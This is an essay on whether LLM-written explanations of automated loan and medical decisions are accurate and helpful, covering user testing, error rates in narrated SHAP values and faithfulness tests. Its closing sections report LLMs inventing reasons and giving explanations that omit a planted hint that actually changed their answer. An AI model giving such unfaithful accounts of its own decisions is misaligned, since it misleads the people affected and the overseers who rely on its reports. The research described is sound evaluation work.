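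*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) shows what this could mean for a doctor, using an invented clinic where staff decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) adds 1, and being over 65 adds 0.5. A clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points go to the specialist. One patient has 1.5 points while her troponin result is pending and 2.5 when it comes back high, so everyone can see that the result changed the decision. The clinic then tries a chatbot. A doctor asks it what would happen if the troponin result were normal and everything else stayed the same, and it answers that this "depends on the overall picture". The exchange is invented, and a real LLM might do better,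 but nothing in the chatbot's design guarantees a definite answer.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, governments should ban black-box models wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal is to make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

Whether a readable model can replace a complex one depends on the data. Rudin says that readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are already meaningful, as they are in loan files and criminal records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but the ability to interpret the results and correct the data improved it significantly. She is also hopeful about readable models for images, but acknowledges that interpretability is much harder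 to define there. Nobody has a model with only three rules that can replace an LLM that reads a whole application and makes the decision.

A bank with a readable model might still want an LLM, for instance to explain the model's rules in an applicant's first language. The LLM's mistakes would be less dangerous because the applicant could check its answers against the printed rules.

### Judging the decision without explaining it

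Taylor makes a more basic objection. She accepts that explaining a decision means, at least in part, identifying a factor without which the decision would have been different. But people often need more than this. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant may reasonably ask why that counts. Perhaps it shows whether someone borrows responsibly, or perhaps it is just correlated with being rich, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. To find out, the applicant needs to know the bank's reason for using that factor.

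Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to explanations like this. First, it isn't clear that anyone can reliably identify which factors made the difference in a complex system. Second, a machine has no reasons to give, and the company, which may have reasons, often keeps them secret. Third, giving people everything they need would require companies to disclose far more about their decisions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers.

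The first obstacle is small for our refused loan, because the bank can change one input and rerun the model. The second obstacle is serious, and an LLM could hide it by inventing a reason the bank never had.

Taylor would judge automated decisions by their outcomes rather than by explanations of them. If a system consistently favours the rich or leads to racist judicial policies, people can object to it on that basis alone, without searching an opaque model for the cause. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists think. Taylor admits it is unclear how well focusing on outcomes would serve the purposes for which people want explanations, such as fairness and control over their own lives.

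Medicine already judges many treatments by their outcomes. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that nobody can yet explain why lithium stabilises mood. He thinks evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, treats his argument as the best objection to its own view. The history of medicine gives London some support. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because a plausible theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence. The theory gave them an explanation to offer patients, but clinical trials showed that it was false.

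Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about medical AI. They think the explanation methods of the time were unlikely to do what supporters hoped for in decisions about individual patients, which was to earn health workers' trust, show how a system reaches its decisions and reduce bias. They recommend thorough validation of the AI instead. They wrote before hospitals could use an LLM to put the output of these methods into words, but their objection still applies because the LLM's explanation depends on the same kind of method.

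Besides looking at a system's outcomes, people can ask whether its decisions are justified. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that if they are, people can trust a reliable system without an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has caught a disease, because this is easier than going to his doctor for a test. This explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since the doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk.

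They apply the distinction to Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. In their view, a SHAP explanation gives him neither kind of reason. It approximates the model after the fact, so it doesn't reveal why the system ranked him where it did, and moral considerations play no part in the calculation. Tom needs to hear how his position reflects factors such as medical need, the chance of a successful transplant and a commitment to ignore race. Sometimes no such account will be convincing. In one example, the first 50 places all go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom is black and in place 57, and Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify that.

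Understanding a system may not make it trustworthy. A hypothetical algorithm for allocating kidneys could be simple and transparent and use sensible criteria, but also lower the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood it perfectly would trust it less because of that rule.

This is a case against LLM explanations in particular, because Babic and colleagues think humans should do the justifying. They doubt that a machine can decide between competing values by learning what people prefer, since majorities can be wrong, as they have been about slavery. They also recognise that an institution could use justifications to placate people, and they reject that purpose. An LLM would suit this misuse well, since it can produce a respectable defence of almost any refusal.

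### People also explain themselves badly

An obvious reply to the first argument is that it demands more of machines than of people. Sarkar himself notes that when people explain what they did, they rarely describe what happened in their brains, and their explanations usually work well enough. Babic and colleagues go further and compare the human mind to a black box. A judge's written opinion may not reveal what led to the ruling, and even the judge may not know. *The Deception of Certainty* recounts London's similar point that doctors' judgements form in a head that is "opaque and often inaccessible to others".

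The comparison shows that it would be unfair to reject LLM explanations just because they aren't perfect reports of an internal process. But a judge has to write down her reasons, and an appeals court examines whether they are good, usually without asking what else might have influenced her. Lawyers can also quote them to her in later cases. Similarly, if a loan officer tells one applicant that two missed payments are disqualifying and then approves another with three, the first applicant has a complaint. An LLM's explanation doesn't commit the bank to anything unless the bank agrees to stand by it.

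The comparison to a person trying to remember her own reasons fits narrated explanations even less well, because the LLM didn't make the decision. It has only limited information about what another system did, like a press officer working from a short memo about another department.

### How much the attribution helps

Defenders of narrated explanations can reply that the memo is accurate. Sarkar's argument is about an LLM that explains itself, and he counts SHAP among the real explanations. If the LLM only puts SHAP values into words correctly, its text has the connection to the model that exoplanations lack.

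Babic and colleagues reject this because they think SHAP is itself a rationalisation. Their main illustration is LIME, a related method that fits a simple straight-line model to the complicated one near a single case. A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so an explanation that fits one applicant may not fit the next. This becomes a problem for an applicant when she acts on the explanation and her case changes. Until then it doesn't seem to matter much, since she is asking about her own case.

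Suppose the score is 0.55 for any debt ratio from 40% to 60%, and drops to 0.45, under the bank's threshold, for any lower ratio. For an applicant whose ratio is 50%, a line fitted close to her case is flat, so LIME would suggest that debt makes no difference, even though she would get the loan at 39%. SHAP could do better because it compares her with a wider population, but it wouldn't show where the drop is. An LLM's faithful account of either result would have the same limits, and probably wouldn't mention them.

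An LLM's narration can also make a good explanation worse. Pafla and colleagues point out that people can understand some models by using them, and that adding an LLM on top can obscure how users' changes affect the output. Users then have text to interpret instead of something they can test. This can happen even when the LLM gets all the numbers right.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate how a black box works, but argues that they can still improve users' practical understanding, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. This position is reasonable, since maps also leave things out and are still useful. It ties the value of an explanation to what people do with it, which researchers can measure, and gives up the stronger claim that the patient is reading the system's actual reasoning.

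### What averages cannot tell one person

The second argument draws its strength from the fact that outcomes are easier to check than reasons, but checking outcomes across a whole population can miss an error in one person's case. An audit might find that a bank's model predicts defaults well and treats men and women equally. The applicant with another customer's missed payments on her record would be one case among thousands, so the audit's result would be the same whether or not the bank corrected her file.

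*"Just" accuracy?* makes a related reply to London, arguing that procedural fairness requires explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate medical resources. A patient who is denied a scarce treatment can accept that the system is accurate on average and still want to know whether it applied the same rules to her as to everyone else.

The comparison with drugs also overlooks that doctors can justify a prescription and see whether it works. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she can tell a patient she is prescribing it because he has bipolar disorder and it has helped others with that diagnosis. If a black box makes the diagnosis, that reason is missing. The patient can also find out whether lithium helps him, and his doctor can change the dose or stop. A refused borrower gets no such feedback. The comparison therefore suits a diagnostic program whose results doctors soon check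 with a biopsy better than it suits a loan model, because no one finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Justifications have a similar gap. Refusing loans to people who miss payments may be reasonable, and the bank can defend that policy without explaining its model. But the policy doesn't justify refusing an applicant who never missed a payment. To find the mistake, that applicant has to know that payment history was part of the decision. Babic and colleagues allow for something like this with judges. They agree that an appeals court should care about a judge's motives if there is evidence that the judge took a bribe, but someone has to find that evidence first.

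The bank could send her the data it used, so that she could find the mistake without an LLM or an explanation. If the model has three inputs, she will see straight away that the missed payments aren't hers, but if it has 130, she may need somebody to tell her which ones mattered.

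## The case for deploying them only after tests with users

On a more cautious view, a bank or hospital may use LLM explanations in high-stakes decisions, but only after showing what they do to the people who read them. The argument has four premises:

1. Explanations influence what people decide.
2. This influence can harm the reader or the person the decision is about.
3. Readers usually cannot detect the harm themselves.
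4. Developers and researchers can.

The argument also relies on the moral principle that anyone who can discover a serious risk to others should do so before exposing them to it. Few people would reject this principle, so whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on its other premises.

### Do the premises hold?

Explanations do not always influence decisions. In the XAIstories comprehension test, people agreed with the credit model equally often whether they read a story or a SHAP plot. But *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a loan-approval experiment with 306 people in which an LLM assistant's persuasive answers led people to trust the system even when its predictions were wrong. One reason to test an explanation with users is that a developer can't tell from its text which of these results to expect.

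An explanation's influence on users can clearly be harmful. In *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) call an explanation misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. Their paper is about systems that recommend things like films, but a refusal letter that convincingly gives the wrong reason also fits their definition.

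Accurate explanations can also do harm. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had LLMs narrate SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one experiment they corrupted the inputs, which made the forecasts unreliable, and the LLMs described the resulting SHAP values as if they made sense. Judges who saw only the data recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts, while judges who also saw a narrative recognised 15%. Checking the text against the SHAP values would not have revealed the problem, because the two matched. The judges were LLMs, though, so the experiment shows only how explanations could mislead people.

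*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), however, suggests that explanations could reduce over-reliance if they suit the way lawyers argue. That may be true of some systems, but the case for testing with users before deployment holds as long as others could do harm.

Readers have trouble detecting the harm because each sees only one case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios, and most participants had an LLM's help. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The LLM told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could have known about the contradiction, but the researchers could see it because they had both transcripts.

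Many readers don't check what they are told, even when they could. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), 12 of the 63 chatbot users surveyed cross-checked the health information they got. Gullibility alone doesn't explain this, since these users were also less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than advice from other online sources. A borrower who is refused a loan can't check the bank's explanation unless the bank gives her its data.

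Some users do notice errors. The applicant knows that the missed payments aren't hers, and some of Bean and colleagues' participants steered the conversation away from the LLM's mistakes. But a person who catches one error doesn't know whether the explanations make people in general more likely to accept wrong decisions. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, expect errors to become harder to notice as models improve, because the output will be more convincing.

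The weakest premise is that developers and researchers can detect the harm. Bean and colleagues detected it by comparing people who used an LLM with people who didn't. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most measures of reliance assume a person accepts or rejects a single piece of advice. In a long chat, influence builds up over many turns, and there may be no agreed right answer to compare the result with. A developer in a focus group for *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* said of AI-written clinical notes that "we don't know how that benefits the patients".

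Maes and colleagues note that a system's owners and developers can have an incentive to persuade users, which may tempt them to overlook how misleading an explanation is. This is a reason to let outsiders run or check the tests. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) recommends third-party audits, but mainly to establish whether an AI system's outputs are reliable, so a bank could pass such an audit and still send misleading letters.

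### Who owes what

*Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* warns that accountability for medical AI is spread among the people who design, develop, deploy and oversee it. Unless they agree on who must test the explanations, each can assume that someone else did.

Researchers should test a method with people before they claim that it helps people, and they should state honestly whom and what they tested. Many skip the test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases like "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of these (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people.

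The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of research. The search would have missed papers that used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues say that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. However, they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had tested their methods on users. Even at that rate, most papers that propose a method for explaining AI to people don't test it with users.

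Some of the tests were also poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many used students in place of the doctors or pilots the method was for. Some simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

Researchers can state the limits of their tests with almost no effort, and several recent papers do. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), on predicting kidney injury, states that it covers one LLM, one task and 300 cases, and that evaluation by clinicians is still to come. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* declines to recommend rules for deployment because it tested one answer per prompt in two languages and involved no real patients. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which examines LLM-written analyses of child-welfare and healthcare data, had no human participants and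 adds that decisions about deployment must also consider institutional power and unequal effects. It is reasonable to ask no more of researchers than this, since they can report what a system does without having to settle whether a welfare office should use it.

Critics of LLM explanations also have a duty to test their claims with users. Lukassen and colleagues advise developers not to "ship on quality alone" and acknowledge that their own work still needs to be repeated with people. But they write that people may be misled even more than their LLM judges were, and that the result is unlikely to reverse in areas such as healthcare and credit. These are guesses, and a study with loan officers could prove them wrong.

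Developers should provide evidence about the users they are selling to. An explanation that helps a radiologist may confuse a patient, so a hospital that wants to show it to patients needs a test with patients. The evidence also has to cover the task. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) says that developers shouldn't present an LLM's stated confidence as a reliable probability unless they have validated it for the specific task and setting.

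The test should also include unusual cases, since Lukassen and colleagues found no significant harm from narratives on ordinary inputs. A bank, for example, should include applicants with errors in their records, who have the most to lose from a letter that makes a wrong refusal sound sensible.

The institution that deploys the system has a duty to monitor its explanations and to remedy the harm when they are wrong. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* notes that an autonomous system can repeat an error at scale, and that its performance can change from one site to another. A developer's test therefore can't guarantee that the explanations will work in a particular hospital. Monitoring does little for the people already affected unless the institution can also provide a remedy. If a bank discovers in June that its letters have given the wrong reason for its decisions since March, it should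 send corrected letters and reopen the appeals of people who relied on the old ones. To do this, it has to keep a copy of every explanation it sends.

### Objections to testing first

The most serious objection is that testing delays something people need. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a medical commentary that blames patients' growing use of chatbots on poor access to care. In a British study, *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a participant who was worried about the overstretched health service said, "We need to seriously consider the risks if AI is not used."

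A simple calculation shows when this objection succeeds. Let p be the probability that a hospital's new explanations help patients. If they do, each patient gains b, and if they don't, each patient loses h. Testing takes up a share d of the system's useful life, and afterwards the hospital uses the system only if it helps. Leaving aside the cost of the test, and assuming the test gives the right answer, it is better to test first when

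(1 − p) × h > p × b × d

A hospital should test the explanations with users first if the expected harm that the test prevents is greater than the expected benefit that patients lose while they wait. If the test takes two months and the system would be useful for two years, patients lose 1/12 of the possible benefit by waiting. When the possible harm and benefit are equal, the hospital should test first unless it is already more than 92% sure that the explanations help. If the possible harm is three times the benefit, it needs to be 97% sure to skip the test.

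Few developers could honestly claim to be that sure about an untested explanation. In Bean and colleagues' study, LLMs usually named a relevant condition when working alone, but people who used them did no better than people who used other sources.

Two months is a realistic length for a simple test. Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks in 2024, although their paper didn't appear until February 2026. A developer can use its own results without waiting for a journal to publish them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A developer can check by repeating a short test when it changes the model. Some patients can also get the explanations while testing continues. Once the explanations have done well in invented scenarios, a hospital could offer them to half of its consenting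 patients, with staff checking the text, and compare the two groups.

Another objection is that small teams can't afford trials. *A comprehensive overview of barriers and strategies for AI implementation in healthcare* lists regulatory approval as a substantial burden on software developers that already delays the use of their products. But a test with the public can be fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting anything they spent on staff, software and the seven doctors who helped to write and assess the scenarios. A test with heart specialists would cost far more per person. A team that can't afford one can still publish its method and say that it is untested, and a hospital that wants to use the method can pay for the test.

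Patients can paste their results into a chatbot the evening they get them, so some may also find it strange to make a hospital test its own explanations for months. But *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* notes that general-purpose LLMs haven't gone through the validation that purpose-built medical systems have. The chatbots' popularity doesn't show that they are safe or, as Developments Today's *The key question is no longer whether medical AI works in principle* warns, that they are beneficial. Their developers can't claim to be surprised by this use, since OpenAI publishes counts of its users' messages about health insurance.

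The objection does affect how the hospital should judge its system, because the fair comparison is with what patients would otherwise do, and increasingly they ask a chatbot. Bean and colleagues' control group, for example, could use any source they would normally use at home. If the hospital's explanations work better than what patients would otherwise use, the hospital has a good case for offering them even if they are imperfect.

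A warning that an explanation "may contain errors" would cost less than tests with users, but it would appear on accurate letters as well as false ones. An applicant who takes it seriously might doubt a correct explanation and waste an appeal, and one who ignores it is no better off. Disclaimers may still help, and Ibrahim and colleagues include them among the measures that can slow users down at critical moments. Teaching the public how to use commercial AI tools, as Flashman (2026) proposes in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, may also help. Because a warning also changes what people do, the institution should test it too.

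### Where the burden of proof lies

If institutions such as banks may use LLM explanations until someone proves harm, refused applicants have to produce the proof. Each applicant has only one letter to go on, but the bank has all the letters, the appeals and the corrected records. The bank also saves money by using the LLM, while applicants bear most of the risk that the explanations don't help. It is therefore fairer to ask the bank for evidence that they do.

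*On the ethical and moral dimensions of using artificial intelligence*, a paper on using AI to summarise medical research, describes a stricter rule. Under its "exhaustive alternatives principle", people may use an insufficiently validated AI tool only when they have run out of other workable options. A bank could not meet this condition for its first refusal letter, because it could instead fill in a fixed sentence from the SHAP table. A clinic might meet it for a patient who urgently needs an explanation in a language that no available interpreter speaks.

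The burden should grow with the stakes, for two reasons. First, if the possible gain and loss both become ten times larger, the inequality above gives the same answer, but the fixed cost of the test matters less. Spending £20,000 to test explanations of film recommendations may be wasteful, but that sum is small compared with the harm of a few unnecessary operations. Second, high-stakes harm is often irreversible, which makes h larger compared with b. A good explanation might save a patient some worry and a second appointment, while a bad one could lead her to refuse treatment until it is too late.

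Suh, Hurley and colleagues compare explanations to drugs, which companies can't distribute without clinical trials even if they are convinced the drugs work. The comparison supports testing but makes it look simpler than it is. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* observes that medical AI changes how people think and how they organise their work, so an explanation that helps a doctor with half an hour per patient may mislead one with five minutes. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) points out that even drug trials often have unrepresentative participants and can quickly become outdated. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on one successful trial indefinitely, particularly if they later replace the LLM.

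Some participants in the British study worried that society holds AI to a higher standard than people, which they called AI exceptionalism. A bank could fairly complain that nobody asked it to test the letters its staff used to write. But if those letters misled applicants, that was also a fault. The bank can include the old letters in the same test, and if the LLM's letters do better, it will have evidence for replacing the old ones.

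## Whether the explanations report what drove the decision

User tests show how explanations affect readers, but a bank can check whether its letters are accurate without them. If an LLM narrates an attribution, software can compare the narration with the attribution before the bank sends the letter. If the LLM explains its own decision, researchers have to change the input, see what the LLM does, and estimate how often its explanations mislead.

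### Three faulty letters

The refused applicant's score rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Her debt ratio added 0.25, her missed payments added 0.15, and her income took off 0.05. Suppose an LLM narrates these numbers three times and makes a different mistake each time:

- The income letter: "Your debt ratio was the main reason for our decision, followed by your missed payments. Your income also counted against you."
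- The order letter: "Your missed payments were the main reason for our decision, followed by your debt ratio. Your income counted slightly in your favour."
- The job letter: "Your debt ratio was the main reason for our decision, followed by your missed payments. Your income counted slightly in your favour, but your unstable job was a concern."

The income letter might persuade her to wait for a pay rise before she applies again, although her income was already helping her. The job letter gives an invented reason. The bank's model has no input for employment, so a steadier job could not change her score. The order letter would lead most borrowers to work on the smaller problem first. It would happen to help her, because the missed payments belong to another customer and correcting the record would probably get her the loan.

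All three letters read equally well, and she has no numbers to compare them with.

### How software checks a narration

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, automated the comparison in two steps. An LLM reads the finished narrative and lists every factor in it, along with the factor's rank, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the score) and its value. An ordinary program then compares this list with the attribution. For ranks, signs and values separately, the result is

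accuracy = correct entries ÷ entries the LLM could extract

A vague phrase such as "your debts are high" contains no value to extract, so it cannot count as a value error. The three letters would score as follows:

| Letter | Correct signs | Correct ranks | Factors the model doesn't use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income letter | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None |
| Order letter | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | None |
| Job letter | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Employment |

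The order letter loses two marks for a single swap. The job letter gets full marks because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues exclude any factor that is not a model input from the calculation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) propose a rule that would catch the job letter's error by requiring every factor in the text to be one that the LLM received in its prompt. They also require the text to give the correct direction of each factor's effect and to mention the most important factor.

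The extraction step seems reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues scrambled the SHAP values behind 60 narratives, and the check flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives the researchers wrote themselves. Seven of those eight contained a real mistake or an ambiguous phrase, so only one was a false alarm.

The alternative is to ask an LLM whether a narrative is accurate, as the Explingo grader does. Zytek and colleagues found that an early version of their grader regularly missed errors in the direction of a feature's effect when the feature's value was correct. It might have passed a letter that gave the applicant's debt ratio correctly but claimed that the ratio had lowered her risk when it had raised it. They added an instruction to the prompt to address this. Extraction leaves less to the LLM's judgement, because a program makes the comparison.

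Some claims in a narrative can't be checked against the attribution. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues prompted their LLMs to suggest why each factor might have mattered, which produced sentences like "aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". They tried to detect unreasonable suggestions with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. This worked for most of the sentences they had altered by hand, but not consistently for narratives that LLMs wrote from falsified attributions, probably because the LLMs made the false claims sound sensible.

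The check also doesn't cover the story structure. The credit narrative by Cedro and Martens would pass because it gives the factors' signs and ranks correctly, even though the sequence it describes isn't in the SHAP values.

A high coverage score can be misleading too. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system that explains clinical predictions, reports that its narratives covered 94% of the total size of the SHAP values. The narratives therefore mentioned nearly all the important factors, but coverage does not measure whether they correctly said which factors raised the prediction and which lowered it, so the income letter would still score 100%.

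### How often narrations are wrong

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested four LLMs on 60 cases about football awards, credit and school results. They ran the experiment four times, so the table gives a range for each kind of error:

| Writer | Wrong signs | Wrong ranks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 2.5–9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 9.2–12.1% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4–1.7% | 13.3–16.2% |
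| Llama 3 70B | 3.8% | 17.1–18.0% |
| The researchers | 2.5–2.9% | 3.4–6.4% |

Most of the LLMs got directions right slightly more often than the people did, and most were worse at putting the factors in order.

A newer study found much higher error rates for some models. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five LLMs explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school places. These are the results for the 100 refused loans:

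| Model | Wrong signs | Wrong ranks | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 16.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large (a later version) | 19.0% | 27.7% | 10.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 32.2% | 29.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.5% | 26.0% | 3.9% |

The two studies used different prompts and models, so the gap between their results has several possible causes. One probable cause is that every narrative in the newer study had to explain a bad outcome. Across its four datasets, 86% of the sign errors presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them, which is the mistake in the income letter.

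The two most expensive models were the most accurate. A bank that sends many letters has a reason to choose a cheap model, and on these figures a cheap model would get about a third of the directions wrong.

Error rates per factor also understate how many letters are faulty. Each loan narrative covered three main factors, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about six of 300 signs wrong, and those errors could fall in anywhere from two to six letters. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counted faulty texts directly. Of its 100 initial narratives by DeepSeek-V3, 31 contained at least one error, even though 95.8% of the signs, 90.0% of the ranks and 99.0% of the values were correct. This batch was the worst of four, chosen to leave room for improvement, so 31% is a pessimistic figure for that model.

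### When the attribution defies common sense

Many of these errors are what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, which sound reasonable but contradict the attribution. In the German credit data they used, having no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history all counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time.

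Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had produced the same effect on purpose. They reversed every sign in the attribution before giving it to the LLM, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to hurt a team's chance of an award. The four models changed between 15% and 31% of the signs back, even though following their instructions would have meant repeating the reversed ones.

In that experiment the LLMs happened to restore the truth, because the researchers had falsified the numbers. In a real bank, a strange number may accurately describe the risk model. If the model does reward people for a bad credit history, it may have learned something odd from its data, and applicants and auditors should find out. An LLM that replaces the strange reason with a sensible one hides the flaw from the people who could object.

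Pratama and Tseng found an extreme case in a credit system they had built. A 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the system predicted a 94% chance of default. The LLM's narrative listed his age, his income and the purpose of the loan as reasons for the high risk, although the attribution showed that all three lowered it. The narrative never mentioned the size of the loan, which was by far the biggest factor. This is one case from phi-2, a very small LLM, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. It does show that a careful prompt is not enough, since the prompt included the correct sign for each factor.

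The mistakes can also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had one to five years of experience. As a result, the model got the direction of the most important factor right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding people's sex from the LLM would not have prevented this, because the error came from the years of experience. None of the differences in accuracy between groups appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

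LLMs also invent reasons when nothing in front of them supports the decision, as in the job letter. In a third of the school cases, all three main factors pointed towards the student passing. Two of the models then presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The fictional school in this study gave remedial classes to anyone whose predicted risk of failing was above 10%, so even a student with good results could be assigned them. The models could have explained this honestly, because the prompt included both the student's predicted risk and the threshold.

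Despite a statement in the prompt that the predictive model did not use health, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in fair or poor health. In nearly half of those mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome.

### Checking and rewriting

A bank can send a faulty narrative back to the LLM. He and Martens built a system in which a checker lists the mistakes and the narrator rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, two rewrites cut the number of faulty narratives from about 30 to three. The simplest version worked best for Claude. In it, the checker reported only that a factor's sign, rank or value was wrong, without giving the correction.

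This result is less reassuring because the same kind of checker decided when a narrative was good enough and counted the faults at the end, so any error it missed would count as a success. He and Martens relied on the earlier test with scrambled values, in which the checker missed nothing, but those narratives contained errors that were more obvious than a single reversed sign. The checker also raised false alarms, often because words such as "slightly" and "minor" left the order of the factors unclear, so some of the remaining faults were not real.

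The results were poor when the researchers also added a second critic to make the text flow better, with 25 to 28 of the narratives still faulty after two rewrites. This critic sometimes suggested grouping similar factors, which changed their order, or reversing a factor's effect so that the story made more sense. A bank that edits its letters for style should therefore recheck them afterwards.

### What an accurate narration leaves out

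Even a narration that passes every check is only as accurate as the attribution behind it. Pratama and Tseng explained their credit model with both SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them differently, and LIME's top factor ranked eleventh under SHAP. A check against SHAP would therefore reject the order letter even if its order matched LIME's ranking.

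The attribution can also describe the model correctly but explain the decision poorly. One input to this credit model was a loan grade from A to G, which already reflected the applicant's past defaults, so the separate record of past defaults ranked sixteenth out of 17 factors. Pratama and Tseng point out that a letter based on these numbers would not mention past defaults, although they affected the outcome through the grade. An applicant with a default wrongly on her file would read about her loan grade and have no reason to check the file.

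Some information is also lost before the LLM starts writing. The prompt listed only the top four factors for each applicant, which on average made up 72% of the total attribution, so even a letter that reported those factors accurately would omit the rest.

An accurate letter also doesn't show the applicant what to change. She needs to lower her score by 0.05 to reach the bank's threshold. Her debt ratio added 0.25, but she can't infer from this that paying off a fifth of her debts would be enough. Doing so might lower her score by 0.10 or not at all. Any advice to reduce her debts is a guess until the bank reruns the model with a smaller debt ratio.

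### Planting a hint

If an LLM makes the decision itself, an explanation can say something true about the applicant and still give the wrong reason for the decision. Maes and colleagues give an example from film recommendations. A service tells a user that it suggested *The Bourne Identity* because he likes spy films. He does like them, and it is a spy film, but the software suggested it because people with similar viewing habits had enjoyed it.

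To test whether an LLM's explanation reports what drove its decision, researchers can plant a reason and see whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a researcher submits a loan application and the LLM approves it. She submits it again with one line added: "The branch manager expects a refusal." The LLM now refuses and explains that the applicant's debt ratio is too high. The debt ratio was the same both times, so it cannot account for the change. LLMs sometimes give different answers to the same question, so she repeats both versions several times to check that the added line caused the refusal. If it did, an explanation that omits it is unfaithful.

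The researcher repeats this with many applications. She excludes those in which the hint did not change the answer, because an explanation need not mention a hint that had no effect. She then calculates the share of changed answers whose explanations mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues in this way in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic's paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both studies showed that a detailed and sensible explanation can leave out a cue that changed the answer, but their figures describe models that companies have since replaced.

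The hint test is also becoming harder to use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that the test depends on models following planted hints, which newer models are less likely to do. If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers, a researcher can estimate how often the explanations mention it, but if it changes only five, each explanation moves the result by 20 percentage points. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

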